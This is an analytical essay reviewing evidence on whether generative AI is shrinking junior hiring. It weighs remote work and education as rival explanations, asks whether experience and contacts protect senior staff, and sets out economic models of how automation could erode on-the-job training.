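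Education is the hardest of these explanations to deal with, because comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. If young graduates were struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, AI would account for at most about half of the gap. But graduate jobs may be exposed to AI because it is good at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach. In that case, the comparison removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

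The estimate also relies heavily on a few unusual occupations, because in the least exposed fifth, no occupation has a workforce that is more than 35 percent graduates. Occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees are more informative. There too, young people's employment fell in the most exposed occupations and rose in the least exposed ones, a pattern that problems specific to graduates can't explain.

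### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that economists have been blaming AI for the effects of working from home. They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Occupations that rank high for AI exposure also tend to rank high for remote work, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings (1 would mean they were identical). Software developers are near the top of both rankings and electricians are near the bottom.

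Lambert and Schindler found that their remote work and AI measures, taken separately, predicted the decline in junior hiring about equally well. A difference of two standard deviations on either measure, roughly the gap between an occupation well below average and one well above it, was associated with a drop of about 5 percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. For example, compared with carpenters, about one in twenty new hires of financial analysts had switched from a junior to a senior. When Lambert and Schindler included both measures, the link with remote work remained, but the link with AI shrank sharply and was often undetectable.

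Firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 hired relatively fewer juniors in 2023 to 2025 than firms with a similar mix of occupations that didn't advertise such jobs.

*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, estimates that remote work explains 64 percent of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates, because it makes newcomers harder to train. This is similar to what the same economists concluded from their study of feedback among the online retailer's engineers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they found little gap between younger and older graduates' unemployment rates in jobs that people can't do remotely.

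Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, and the gap for young workers shrank only from 18 points to 15. They then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in young people's share of new hires. The results may differ because payrolls record who was actually employed, while online profiles depend on what people choose to post. The payroll study also identifies juniors by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler use a seniority score based on the job and the worker's history.

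Bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks have jobs that are exposed to AI but hard to do from home. Even among occupations that are hard to do from home, young people's employment grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher, so remote work can't easily explain the slower growth.

Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation for weaker junior employment at AI-adopting firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm doesn't rule it out, because remote work may make juniors in particular less attractive to hire. Hosseini and Lichtinger's main checks cover interest rates and the technology boom but not remote work.

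The two explanations, remote work and AI, may also be connected. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, which makes him suspect remote work. But in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in his newsletter Forked Lightning, he argues that the pandemic also split junior jobs into separate tasks in a form that machines can read. When the insurance analyst works from home, her manager has to write down what he wants, and she sends back a file. He could give the same instructions to an AI tool. If Deming is right, AI did more damage where remote work had come first, so it makes little sense to assign each cause a percentage of the decline.

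Remote work probably explains the start of the decline better than AI does. AI is a more likely reason that the decline has kept growing in the payroll data since 2023, particularly in on-site jobs. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects of AI on jobs, and their data end in 2025.

### Why other figures show less

The payroll sample leans towards large firms and exposed occupations, so its figures don't represent the whole country. In the payroll data, employment of the youngest workers grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. The Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows a gap of only 2 points over the same period, which could be due to chance.

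The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where the Census survey shows young people in exposed occupations doing better than their peers. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses may explain some of this difference. The safest reading is that hiring of young people into exposed office jobs has fallen a good deal, but that the 19 percent figure doesn't apply to young workers nationwide.

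Unemployment figures are even less alarming. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to study the class of 2026. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. They focused on June, July and August, when new graduates look for work and their unemployment rate is usually almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

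Unemployment among young graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted the "sidelined unemployed", who say they want a job but aren't actively looking. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

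Junior hiring can fall sharply even while few graduates are unemployed. In an invented example, insurers used to hire 100 new graduates as analysts and now hire 80. Of the other 20, 16 find work in shops or other offices, 2 go back to university, and 2 are still looking. Employment of young analysts has fallen by 20 percent, but only about 2 percent of the graduates in the labour market are unemployed.

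Young people in South Korea seem to be taking less secure jobs than the ones they wanted. In a further report in October 2026, the Bank of Korea said that in earlier slumps young people mostly waited for a good job, which pushed up unemployment, but now they take worse ones. Jun (2026), in *Chip-led growth, AI erode youth job quality*, writes that more of them have gone into temporary or daily work since 2023. Hong (2026), in *AI에 밀리고 경력직에 치이고*, reports the bank's estimate that the number of young people entering the better part of the labour market, where jobs are regular, has fallen by about 15 to 20 percent.

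The earlier summers in Fairlie and Wu's comparison already include much of the decline, because the payroll gap had reached 15 percent by July 2025. This made a sudden jump in 2026 easier to detect than a problem that had built up over three years. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 had already risen from 3.6 percent in March 2019 to 5.6 percent in March 2026, according to the New York Fed (2026). It has also risen over the past three years among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed jobs, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*. That suggests the job market is weak for beginners in general, whether or not AI is making it worse.

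Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about AI use at work to official employment records in Denmark. They found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, according to Lambert and Schindler. But if firms respond to AI by leaving junior posts unfilled, existing employees' pay and hours may not change. A Swedish study by Lodefalk and colleagues looked instead at hiring and employees' ages. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, it found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 5.5 percent relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. Denmark and Sweden have similar economies, so the results may differ mainly because the studies measured different things.

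Job advertisements are harder to reconcile with the payroll data. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Audoly, Guerin and Topa, Liberty Street Economics, 2026) compares American advertisements for occupations more and less exposed to AI. As in the figures Harker cited, advertisements for the more exposed occupations began to fall behind before ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. Within those occupations, advertisements for junior and senior posts moved together.

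However, a firm can advertise an entry-level job and give it to someone with four years' experience, especially when experienced people are also looking for work. Payrolls would then show fewer young workers even if the number of junior advertisements hadn't changed. Audoly and colleagues also used a stricter measure of exposure to AI, based partly on how people actually use it, so fewer jobs count as highly exposed. These differences could explain why the findings conflict, but nobody has shown that they do.

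Results also conflict for firms that use AI. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* describes research that found no reduction in job advertisements at firms or in industries with more AI adoption, whereas Hosseini and Lichtinger found that adopters advertised fewer jobs. The Fed research covers total advertisements, so increases in some occupations could offset falls in others. This can't fully explain the conflict, because Hosseini and Lichtinger's figure also covers all advertisements. The two studies may have identified different kinds of firms as adopters.

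In the New York Fed's latest regional survey, which Liberty Street Economics summarised in September 2026, more than 60 percent of service firms reported using AI, up from 40 percent a year earlier. Layoffs were uncommon. Some firms had cut back hiring because of AI, while others had hired people to help them use it. The most common response was to retrain existing staff.

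## Whether experience and contacts are what protects senior staff

A 45-year-old accountant usually has more experience and contacts than a 23-year-old one. She also does different tasks, would cost more to dismiss, and got her job before firms cut back on hiring. Any of these differences could explain why employment in AI-exposed occupations has held up among older workers while falling among the youngest. The argument's third premise includes only experience and contacts.

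### Occupations that rely on tacit knowledge

To test whether experience protects senior staff, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the payroll data to check whether workers do better in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge. They had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, rate 7,514 job titles with descriptions from 1 to 10, separately for codified and tacit knowledge. Its instructions classed mathematics, law and programming as codified, for example, and negotiating, coaching and mechanical know-how as tacit. The researchers then averaged the scores for each occupation and split the occupations into high and low on each scale, so an occupation could be high on both.

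Since November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has grown more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. Employment of mid-career and senior workers has grown faster in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing what people learn from textbooks and making what they learn by practice more valuable.

The finding for young workers is no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. This is unsurprising, because universities mostly teach codified knowledge. The finding for experienced workers remains significant after the same adjustment.

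Even that finding is only suggestive. The test rates occupations rather than individual workers, so it can't show that older workers kept their jobs because they had more tacit knowledge than their younger colleagues. The comparison also leaves out how exposed each occupation is to AI. The instructions count building work and therapy as tacit, and experienced builders and therapists could be doing well because more people want houses and therapy.

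The scores also depend on debatable choices. For instance, customer service counts as tacit knowledge, but an AI tool has already learned much of what the best customer-support agents do. Neither score covers knowledge of a particular employer, so the test can't show whether it helps to know that Leeds closes its books early.

### Workers who already have a job

Protection seems to start surprisingly early in a career. For each age group, the payroll study also compares employment growth in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth.

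| Age | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | 18 points lower |
| 26–30 | 5 points lower (could be chance) |
| 31–34 | 1 point lower (could be chance) |
| 35–40 | No difference |
| 41–49 | 3 points higher (could be chance) |
| 50 and over | 1 point lower (could be chance) |

In a second sample, of firms followed only since 2021, the gap for people in their late twenties is 7 points and unlikely to be due to chance. But in both samples a 32-year-old seems to be about as safe as a 45-year-old. If judgement that takes decades to build were what protected senior staff, that protection should grow more slowly with age than it does here.

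Perhaps a few years of practice are enough to protect workers. Timing could also explain the difference between the age groups. People aged 26 to 30 in June 2026 were about 22 to 27 when ChatGPT came out, so many of them already had a job. Those aged 22 to 25 were about 18 to 22, and most still had to find their first job.

When a firm stops hiring, the number of young workers falls fastest, regardless of what its workers know. Suppose a firm has ten employees of every age from 22 up, so 40 are aged 22 to 25 and 90 are aged 41 to 49. For a year it hires nobody and nobody leaves. Ten of the young workers turn 26, so that group shrinks to 30, a fall of 25 percent. Ten of the older workers turn 50, but ten others turn 41, so that group stays at 90.

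The American labour market has been a milder version of this since 2022, with hiring and separations down at all ages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that such a market could hurt young people in exposed occupations most, because those jobs more often require a degree, so people start them later. They doubt that this explains the whole gap, because firms have cut hiring of young people into exposed jobs below the level needed to keep their numbers steady, and a similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree.

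That is a good reason to think something is wrong in exposed occupations in particular, but it doesn't explain why older workers there are safe. They may be safe mainly because firms have so far responded by hiring less, which doesn't directly harm people who already have a job and stay in it.

One finding slightly favours the view that experience protects senior staff. In occupations with few graduates, the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI is visible among workers up to the age of 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may be less of a buffer in these occupations. If simply having a job were what protected workers, a 29-year-old file clerk should be as safe as a 29-year-old accountant. But clerks may change employers more often, in which case fewer of them have a settled job to protect them.

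### Dismissal costs, seniority rules and tasks

Long-serving staff are often expensive to dismiss. In Brazil, for example, severance pay is roughly proportional to a worker's wage multiplied by their years at the firm. Someone with ten years' service would therefore get about twenty times as much as someone with one year's service and half the pay. A firm that expects to need fewer people can avoid these costs by not replacing those who leave.

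This kind of protection could end suddenly. Margolis and Montana (2024), in *Who Gets to Stay?*, point out that in France the cost of each extra dismissal falls as a firm dismisses more people. French firms therefore have a reason to put off small cuts and make a large one. If hardly any senior staff lose their jobs for some years, that is weaker evidence of lasting safety in a country like France than in one where firms adjust staffing gradually.

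Some firms also have a "last in, first out" rule, under which they lay off the newest employees first. Lockheed's union contract similarly let senior workers take juniors' jobs when orders fell. These rules reward long service even if the worker has learned nothing from it. But they apply to layoffs, so they can't explain much of a decline that has come mainly from reduced hiring.

The tasks that senior staff do are a more promising explanation. Hosseini and Lichtinger divide AI's effect on the demand for juniors into three parts:

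change in demand for juniors = − work AI takes over − time saved on the remaining work + work passed down from seniors

Suppose the insurance analyst spends 20 hours a week cleaning data and 20 hours drafting reports. AI takes over the cleaning and halves her drafting time. She now has 10 hours of work, unless the company wants more reports or her manager gives her some of his tasks.

Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for this last possibility in job advertisements at firms that had adopted AI. They found no measurable shift of typically senior tasks into advertisements for juniors, so there is little sign that juniors got new work to replace what AI had taken over. Data on the use of Claude also suggest that senior staff's tasks are safer, because people tend to hand over tasks typical of junior occupations entirely but more often use Claude as an aid in tasks typical of senior ones.

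It is hard to tell whether tasks or experience protect senior staff, because managers give difficult work to people who have learned how to do it. If the tasks themselves protect people, a company could make a capable junior's job safer now by giving her some of a senior colleague's work, but she would have to wait if protection comes only from long experience.

### Whether contacts save jobs

Some of the clearest evidence that contacts protect people comes from senior executives at large companies. In *Protecting Your Friends*, Hadlock, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied executives who ran divisions of American public companies between 2000 and 2015. They counted an executive as connected to the chief executive if the two had attended the same school, had previously worked for the same employer, or shared a social tie such as a club.

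Connected executives were about 40 percent less likely to leave in circumstances that suggested the company had pushed them out, and about 75 percent more likely to be promoted within the company. Executives without connections were more likely to leave when their divisions did badly, but poor results made no difference for connected executives.

Hadlock and colleagues found little sign that a chief executive keeps a friend on because she knows he is better than his results. Connected executives who survived a bad year did not then improve their divisions unusually quickly, and share prices tended to fall when companies promoted them. Connected executives who lost their jobs were especially unlikely to find another senior post. The protection was stronger in divisions far from the company's main business, where a chief executive may depend more on someone she trusts to tell her what is going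 on. On balance, though, the protection looks more like the result of favouritism than of good information.

The contacts in this study are very different from the insurance analyst's. The typical executive was 51, and the tie was to the person who could dismiss him. Few first-year analysts went to school with the chief executive, and an AI tool that answers their questions won't affect ties of that kind.

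Favouritism also occurs lower down in firms, but it depends on how managers are paid. *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace* describes an experiment that changed how a firm paid its managers. On fixed wages, managers favoured workers they had social ties with, regardless of ability. When their pay began to depend on the average productivity of the people they managed, they concentrated on the ablest workers, regardless of social ties. The experiment measured how managers treated people at work, not whom they dismissed. Still, it suggests that a junior's friendship with her manager would protect her least where the manager's pay depends on cutting costs or raising output.

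Having close colleagues isn't always an advantage. In *Fitting In or Standing Out?*, Goldberg, Srivastava and colleagues (2016) analysed more than 10 million emails exchanged over five years by 601 employees of a technology firm. They measured how far each person's contacts formed a closed circle and how closely the person's language matched that of colleagues, then compared both with how the person's career went. According to Stanford GSB, they treated involuntary exits as an especially clear sign of failure.

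In one study, people who wrote like their colleagues did better. People in closed circles generally did worse, but a closed circle helped those whose language did not fit in. A newcomer who hasn't yet picked up how people talk at the firm may benefit from a small group of close colleagues, while someone who already fits in may do better with contacts in several parts of the company. The study covers only one firm, and people whose careers are going well may find it easier to make varied contacts.

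Ties among staff may also affect what an employer does with a whole group of workers. In *Why Do Employers Retrain At-Risk Workers?*, Cappelli used a national American sample to study why some employers retrain people whose jobs are disappearing while others lay them off and hire replacements. Employers were more likely to retrain at-risk workers if their way of working relied on relationships among staff. This could be one reason firms in the New York Fed's survey most often responded to AI by retraining. It would also mean that employers would have less reason to keep a group together if AI tools made its members depend on each other less.

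### Former colleagues and the next job

Contacts can also help after a dismissal. *Social Networks and Labor Market Outcomes* (d'Adda, Gagete Miranda and Righetto, 2025) follows about 13 million Brazilians who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2008 and 2015, meaning layoffs in which a firm let go at least a third of its workers.

For each person who was laid off, the researchers found everyone she had worked with in the previous five years, except colleagues from the same layoff, and calculated what share of them had jobs when she lost hers. They then compared people who had lost their jobs at the same firm in the same year and were either both blue-collar or both white-collar, because people with good contacts may also have worked for better firms or in more prosperous places.

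| Effect of a 10-point higher share of former colleagues in work | Time out of work | Hourly wage in the next job |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 1.3% shorter | 0.7% higher |
| Blue-collar | 1.4% shorter | 0.7% higher |
| White-collar | 0.9% shorter | 0.9% higher |

An earlier version of the study by d'Adda and colleagues also found that the chance of having a job within a year rose by 0.94 percentage points.

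These effects are real but small. An office worker who would otherwise have been out of work for 200 days would find a job about two days sooner. However, most of the former colleagues in the data were probably not her friends and may not have known she needed a job. Help from a few who knew her work well could matter much more than these averages suggest.

The results also provide little evidence about people with no former colleagues, because the researchers compared workers who had the same number of former colleagues but different shares of them in work. New graduates have hardly any former colleagues. Only about 10 percent of the white-collar workers had degrees, so many were not in the kind of graduate jobs people now worry about.

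Contacts help only if a person uses them. Kellogg Insight's *Status and the Social Network* describes research on which contacts come to mind after a job loss. A laid-off vice president of a technology firm, with a Harvard business degree, made three new contacts a day, starting with a colleague he hadn't spoken to for eight years. A laid-off car worker narrowed down the people he thought might help. If this is typical, two people with the same number of contacts could get very different amounts of help from them.

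When firms cut junior hiring, a graduate with good contacts may get one of the remaining jobs ahead of someone without them, but the number of jobs stays the same. Contacts could therefore affect which juniors lose out without being the reason that juniors as a group do.

### When anyone can write a good application

A newcomer without contacts used to be able to make an impression by writing a good application. The economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling explains why this worked. A tailored letter takes effort, and the effort is worthwhile only for some people:

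write a tailored letter if: increase in the chance of getting the job × value of the job > cost of writing the letter

Suppose, with invented figures, that a tailored letter raises an applicant's chance of winning a $200 job by 5 percentage points, which makes the letter worth $10. A good programmer quickly understands what the employer needs and can write it in $6 worth of time. A weak one would need $15 worth of time, so he sends a standard letter, and the employer can tell the two apart. If an AI tool can write a tailored letter for either applicant at almost no cost, both send one, and the employer can no longer use the letters to tell them apart.

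*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found this pattern on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs such as programming. Employers there receive about 60 applications within a few minutes, as Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. Before AI writing tools became common, making an application one standard deviation more tailored raised an applicant's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, on a site where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Applicants who sent tailored applications had also put in more effort and were more likely to finish the job. After the tools became common, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the applicant would finish the job.

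Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from written applications. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers won jobs 19 percent less often, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Good programmers tend to charge more, so they win fewer jobs when employers can compare little except price. The simulation is based on data from before the tools spread, so these figures don't measure how hiring has changed since.

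Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied employers on the same website after it introduced its own AI tool for writing applications in April 2023. The link between a tailored letter and an employer getting in touch weakened by 52 percent. The link between the applicant's reputation score, which is based on reviews of past jobs, and an employer getting in touch strengthened by 22 percent. Cui and colleagues warn that this shift could favour established workers over newcomers. They found no change in overall hiring, though they followed the market for only about five months after the tool appeared.

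Convenience may explain some of the shift, since the website lists applicants partly by reputation and a busy employer might contact whoever is at the top. Reputation is also a poor substitute for a good letter. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible facts about a worker account for only about 3 percent of the differences in ability that applications used to reveal. If so, employers who rely on reputation are turning away newcomers without learning much about the people they hire.

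Experiments outside the website also suggest that AI makes applicants harder to tell apart. Columbia Business School describes research by Bo Cowgill and colleagues in which AI made evaluators 4 to 9 percent worse at distinguishing skilled candidates from less qualified ones. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, without getting them more interviews. AI mostly improved standard passages that recruiters didn't care much about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people. An applicant who writes well may therefore still stand out if she can convince the recruiter that she wrote the letter herself.

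This probably makes contacts more valuable. A former manager who recommends someone puts his own reputation at risk, and no writing tool can produce his recommendation. That would further hurt newcomers, whose cover letters have already become less useful and who know few people who could vouch for them. But none of these studies measured referrals. Employers and workers on Freelancer.com are usually strangers, so employers there turned to reviews. A company with an office can also interview applicants, set them a test or take them on for a summer, all of which give an unknown graduate a chance.

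### A weak clue from universities

Hosseini and Lichtinger ranked juniors' universities by prestige and found that employment at AI-adopting firms fell most, in relative terms, among juniors from mid-ranked universities. It fell less among those from the most and least prestigious universities.

Contacts could explain why graduates of the most prestigious universities did better than those in the middle of the ranking, because they often know people who can recommend them. But ability could also explain it, as could employers' trust in a university's name now that they trust letters less. Contacts can't easily explain why graduates of the least prestigious universities also did better than those in the middle. They presumably have the fewest useful contacts, so they should have fared worst if contacts were the main protection. These graduates may be cheaper to employ, or do work that AI can't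 yet take over.

None of these studies measures both workers' contacts and AI-related job loss. The payroll records and résumés show who has a job, but not whether they have colleagues who would speak up for them. The studies of layoffs and former colleagues measure contacts, but the job losses in them were unrelated to generative AI. So it is reasonable to believe that contacts help people keep or find work in general, but there is no direct evidence that they explain why senior staff have been safer from AI.

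### Reasons to doubt that seniors will stay safe

Senior staff cost more to employ, so if an AI tool brings a junior's work close to a senior colleague's standard, a firm could save more by dismissing the senior than the junior. The employment data show no sign that firms are generally doing this.

Margolis and Montana's study of French mass layoffs suggests that pay affects who loses their job less than one might think. The study compared four worker characteristics by estimating how much a one-standard-deviation difference in each changed the likelihood of job loss.

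| Characteristic | Change in the likelihood of losing the job |
|---|---|
| Higher worker quality | 2.99% lower |
| Social skills fit the firm's needs less well | 1.23% higher |
| Cognitive skills fit the firm's needs less well | 1.00% higher |
| Worker costs more than the market rate for the same tasks | 0.13% higher |

But a senior lawyer counts as expensive in this study only if she earns more than other people doing the same tasks. If AI allowed a junior to take over those tasks, her whole salary might start to look too high. The findings also give little reason to rely on long service, because being good compared with their peers protected people most. After the layoffs, firms needed more social skills and less cognitive and manual skill. That would favor a senior employee who is good with clients over one whose strength is technical analysis.

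Companies have often relied on young employees to teach older ones about technology, but MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues* describes a study that casts doubt on whether juniors have an advantage from knowing generative AI better. In July and August 2023, researchers interviewed 78 consultants with one or two years' experience who had just used GPT-4 on a business problem. The researchers asked what difficulties the tool might cause with managers and how to deal with those difficulties.

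The juniors were keen but gave beginners' advice, mostly about changing people's habits on a single project. To deal with mistakes, for example, they proposed training users to check the tool's answers. AI experts would be more likely to choose a model that links to its sources, or to use AI only where some errors are acceptable.

This casts doubt on the idea that young people naturally understand AI, but it doesn't show that their managers understood it any better. The researchers compared the juniors with AI experts and did not ask senior consultants the same questions. GPT-4 had also been out for only a few months, and today's juniors have had much longer to learn. Being good with AI tools may not protect anyone for long, since the tools keep getting easier to use.

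The most serious challenge to the idea that experience protects senior staff is that AI may learn the kind of judgement people once thought only experience could teach. The customer-support tool, which picked up the best agents' habits from their chats, is an early example.

Some kinds of judgement are probably harder for AI to learn because the results take longer to appear. In a support chat, it is soon clear whether the advice worked, whereas a manager who decides to trust a client may not find out for years whether she was right. In the payroll study, experienced workers have so far done well in occupations rich in tacit knowledge, but that may not last if AI learns more of what they know from experience.

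If general judgement loses its value before inside knowledge does, experienced people who are new to a firm may be more at risk than younger staff who know it well. An engineer with twenty-five years' experience who has just joined a firm would be competing with AI at what she does best, and would have few colleagues to defend her. A 24-year-old who understands the firm's billing system might be safer, at least until the firm records what he knows.

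## How lost training could weaken job security later

Suppose AI tools take over the insurance company's Monday file, and five years later its analysts are less skilled than earlier analysts were at the same stage. The argument's fourth premise is that these analysts will also be less secure in their jobs. Nobody can check this directly yet, but since 2025 several economists have modeled how automation could damage training. Their models give good reason to think it could, but they cover hiring and skill levels more than job loss.

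### Paying for training with work

In Becker's account, a trainee pays for general training by accepting a lower wage. But a wage can't fall below zero, and some training is worth far more than a novice could give up in pay. In Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Trainees Get Stuck with So Much Grunt Work?* (2018), the Kellogg economist Luis Rayo gives the example of a famous sushi chef who might want five million dollars to close her restaurant and teach one novice. The novice doesn't have the money, and the chef can't rely on a promise to pay later, because once he knows everything he can open his own restaurant without paying her.

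An apprentice cook works in exchange for training. The chef teaches him slowly to keep getting his work, perhaps taking ten years to teach what he could learn in two. For much of that time he isn't ready for skilled work, so he chops vegetables. If a machine can chop them for almost nothing, he can no longer exchange that work for training.

Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, worked out which version of this bargain earns the expert most. In that version, she first teaches the novice, for free, just enough to produce about 37 percent (1/e) of what a fully trained worker would. He then works for her in exchange for the rest of his training.

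A simplified example with invented figures shows where the number comes from. The interest rate is 10 percent, and a novice hands over everything he produces while he trains. If he could already earn £40,000 a year elsewhere, staying another year costs him £40,000, which at that interest rate is worth the same as an extra £4,000 a year for life. The expert therefore has to teach him enough each year to raise his output by £4,000, or 10 percent, and she has no reason to teach him more.

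Because his output grows as fast as interest reduces the value of later payments, each year of training is worth the same to her in today's money:

value to the expert = novice's starting output × years of training

| Novice's starting output | Years until he produces £100,000 | Value to the expert today |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 16 | £322,000 |
| £36,800 | 10 | £368,000 |
| £60,000 | 5 | £306,000 |

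A junior worker produces little for years if his mentor starts him at too low a level, but he soon has nothing left to learn from her if she starts him too high.

### When AI raises the floor

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add AI to this bargain. A novice who can do no more than AI does by itself has nothing to offer, so his training has to start above that level, which Rayo calls the floor. AI may also raise the ceiling, meaning what a fully trained worker can produce with its help. The result depends on the ratio between them:

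expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained worker ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to beat AI

If the ratio is above e, training is at least as profitable for the expert as it was before AI. In the example, an AI tool whose unaided work is worth £30,000 a year changes nothing, because the expert would start the novice at £36,800 anyway. If the tool's work is worth £60,000 and a trained worker's output stays at £100,000, the ratio is only 1.7, so training lasts five years and is worth a sixth less to the expert. But if the same tool raises a trained worker's output to £180,000, the ratio is 3 and training is worth more to her than before.

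Training can continue even when the ratio is below e. In the conference slides *AI and the Future of Talent*, Garicano (2025) warns of collapse especially where taking someone on is expensive. In the example, the expert still gains £306,000 from a five-year apprenticeship, so she would go ahead if recruiting and settling in the novice cost £50,000, but not if it cost £320,000.

Shorter training may even benefit the novice, who now qualifies five years sooner. The expert had been prolonging his training for her own benefit. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes the same thing at a law firm, where junior associates start on more advanced work, bill more for it and finish training earlier. The partners then gain less from hiring junior associates, and the harm falls on the people the firm doesn't hire as a result.

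To find the ratio for a real job, a company would have to compare what a highly trained person produces with AI to what AI produces alone. That would be difficult in an office where the person and the AI work on the same document, and each new model could change the ratio.

### Learning from a weaker expert

In Ide's model, training can get worse even if every junior keeps a job. People are novices for one period and experts for the next, and each generation is the same size. A novice works for one expert and ends up with exactly that expert's skill. Each expert's work consists of N routine tasks, of which machines do I, and every remaining task takes one novice:

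novices per expert = N − I

If there are six tasks and machines do two of them, an expert needs four novices for the rest. There are only as many novices as experts, so only a quarter of the experts can have any. Novices accept lower pay to learn from better experts, so competition leads them to the best quarter. In general, if machines do I of N tasks, 1/(N − I) of the experts do all the training.

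If AI takes over one more task, each expert needs three novices and the top third of experts do the training. All the novices still have jobs, but some of them now learn from people who were not good enough to take on novices before.

Ide assumes that skill follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far ahead of everyone else. If the distribution has an exponent of 2, the share of experts with at least k times the lowest skill is 1/k². The top quarter therefore starts at twice the lowest skill, because 1/2² is a quarter, and the top third starts at about 1.73 times the lowest skill, because 1/1.73² is a third. Everyone in the next generation has learned from someone above that line, so the whole distribution moves up by the same factor:

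growth in skill per generation = (N − I)^(1/exponent)

With four novices per expert, skill grows each generation by a factor of the square root of 4, or 2. With three, the factor is the square root of 3, or about 1.73. After five generations, skill would be 32 times its original level with four novices per expert and about 16 times with three. These growth rates are only illustrative, but they show how the effect of a small change in who teaches whom can build up.

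Output rises at first, because machines do the newly automated task better than novices did and because more experts are now producing. If machines are 50 percent better at the task, Ide's formula gives an immediate jump of 73 percent. Output then grows more slowly than it would have without the change, and by the fourth generation it is lower.

Experts have no reason to prevent this, because of the limit on wages. The best experts have more applicants than places. Novices would pay to train with them, but they have no money and can't borrow it, because a lender can't repossess skills. So when a machine can do a novice's task, the expert compares only what the novice and the machine would produce today. She ignores what the training would later have been worth to the novice and to the people the novice would have taught.

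Several things could reverse the result. AI might save the best experts so much supervision time that they take on more projects. An expert who used to run one project with four novices might run one and a half projects with three novices each, training 4.5 people instead of 4. New kinds of junior work would also give the best experts more novices. Automating a task doesn't harm training if novices learn nothing from it. For example, the butchers' apprentices whom supermarkets left on the meat-wrapping machine would have lost little training if the wrapping had been fully automated.

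Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI suggests there are fewer junior positions alongside the best experts, and cites the fall in junior employment at firms that adopted it. That evidence is indirect because it doesn't show where juniors went instead, and Ide has only anecdotal reports that graduates are joining smaller and less prestigious firms. Some juniors may not be doing that kind of work at all, which Ide's model doesn't allow for.

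### How many juniors a firm needs

Ide holds the number of junior jobs fixed. Friebel and colleagues ask how many juniors an employer needs if its seniors all start as juniors. In each period, a share d_h of seniors and a share d_l of juniors leave. A junior has a chance q of learning enough to qualify as a senior.

seniors next period = (1 − d_h) × seniors + (1 − d_l) × q × juniors

For the number of seniors to stay the same, the juniors who qualify and stay have to replace the seniors who leave:

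(1 − d_l) × q × juniors = d_h × seniors

juniors ÷ seniors = d_h ÷ ((1 − d_l) × q)

In one of their simulations, 45 percent of seniors and 40 percent of juniors leave each period, and a junior who stays has a 10 percent chance of qualifying as a senior. To replace the seniors who leave, the firm needs 0.45 ÷ (0.6 × 0.1) = 7.5 juniors for every senior. If AI triples the chance of qualifying to 30 percent, the firm needs only 2.5. The formula doesn't include how much work each person does, so a rise in productivity doesn't change the ratio in the long run.

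It does change the number of jobs, though. The simulated firm has 100 tasks, and in each period a junior can do 1 task and a senior can do 1.8.

| | Juniors | Seniors | Juniors per senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 81 | 11 | 7.5 |
| Juniors learn three times as fast | 58 | 23 | 2.5 |
| Everyone does twice as much work | 40 | 5 | 7.5 |

Faster learning permanently turns some junior jobs into senior ones. Higher productivity keeps the ratio of junior to senior jobs the same, but in this example it halves the number of jobs at both levels. That assumes the number of tasks stays the same. If lower costs attract enough new business, new firms enter the market and total junior employment can rise with either faster learning or higher productivity.

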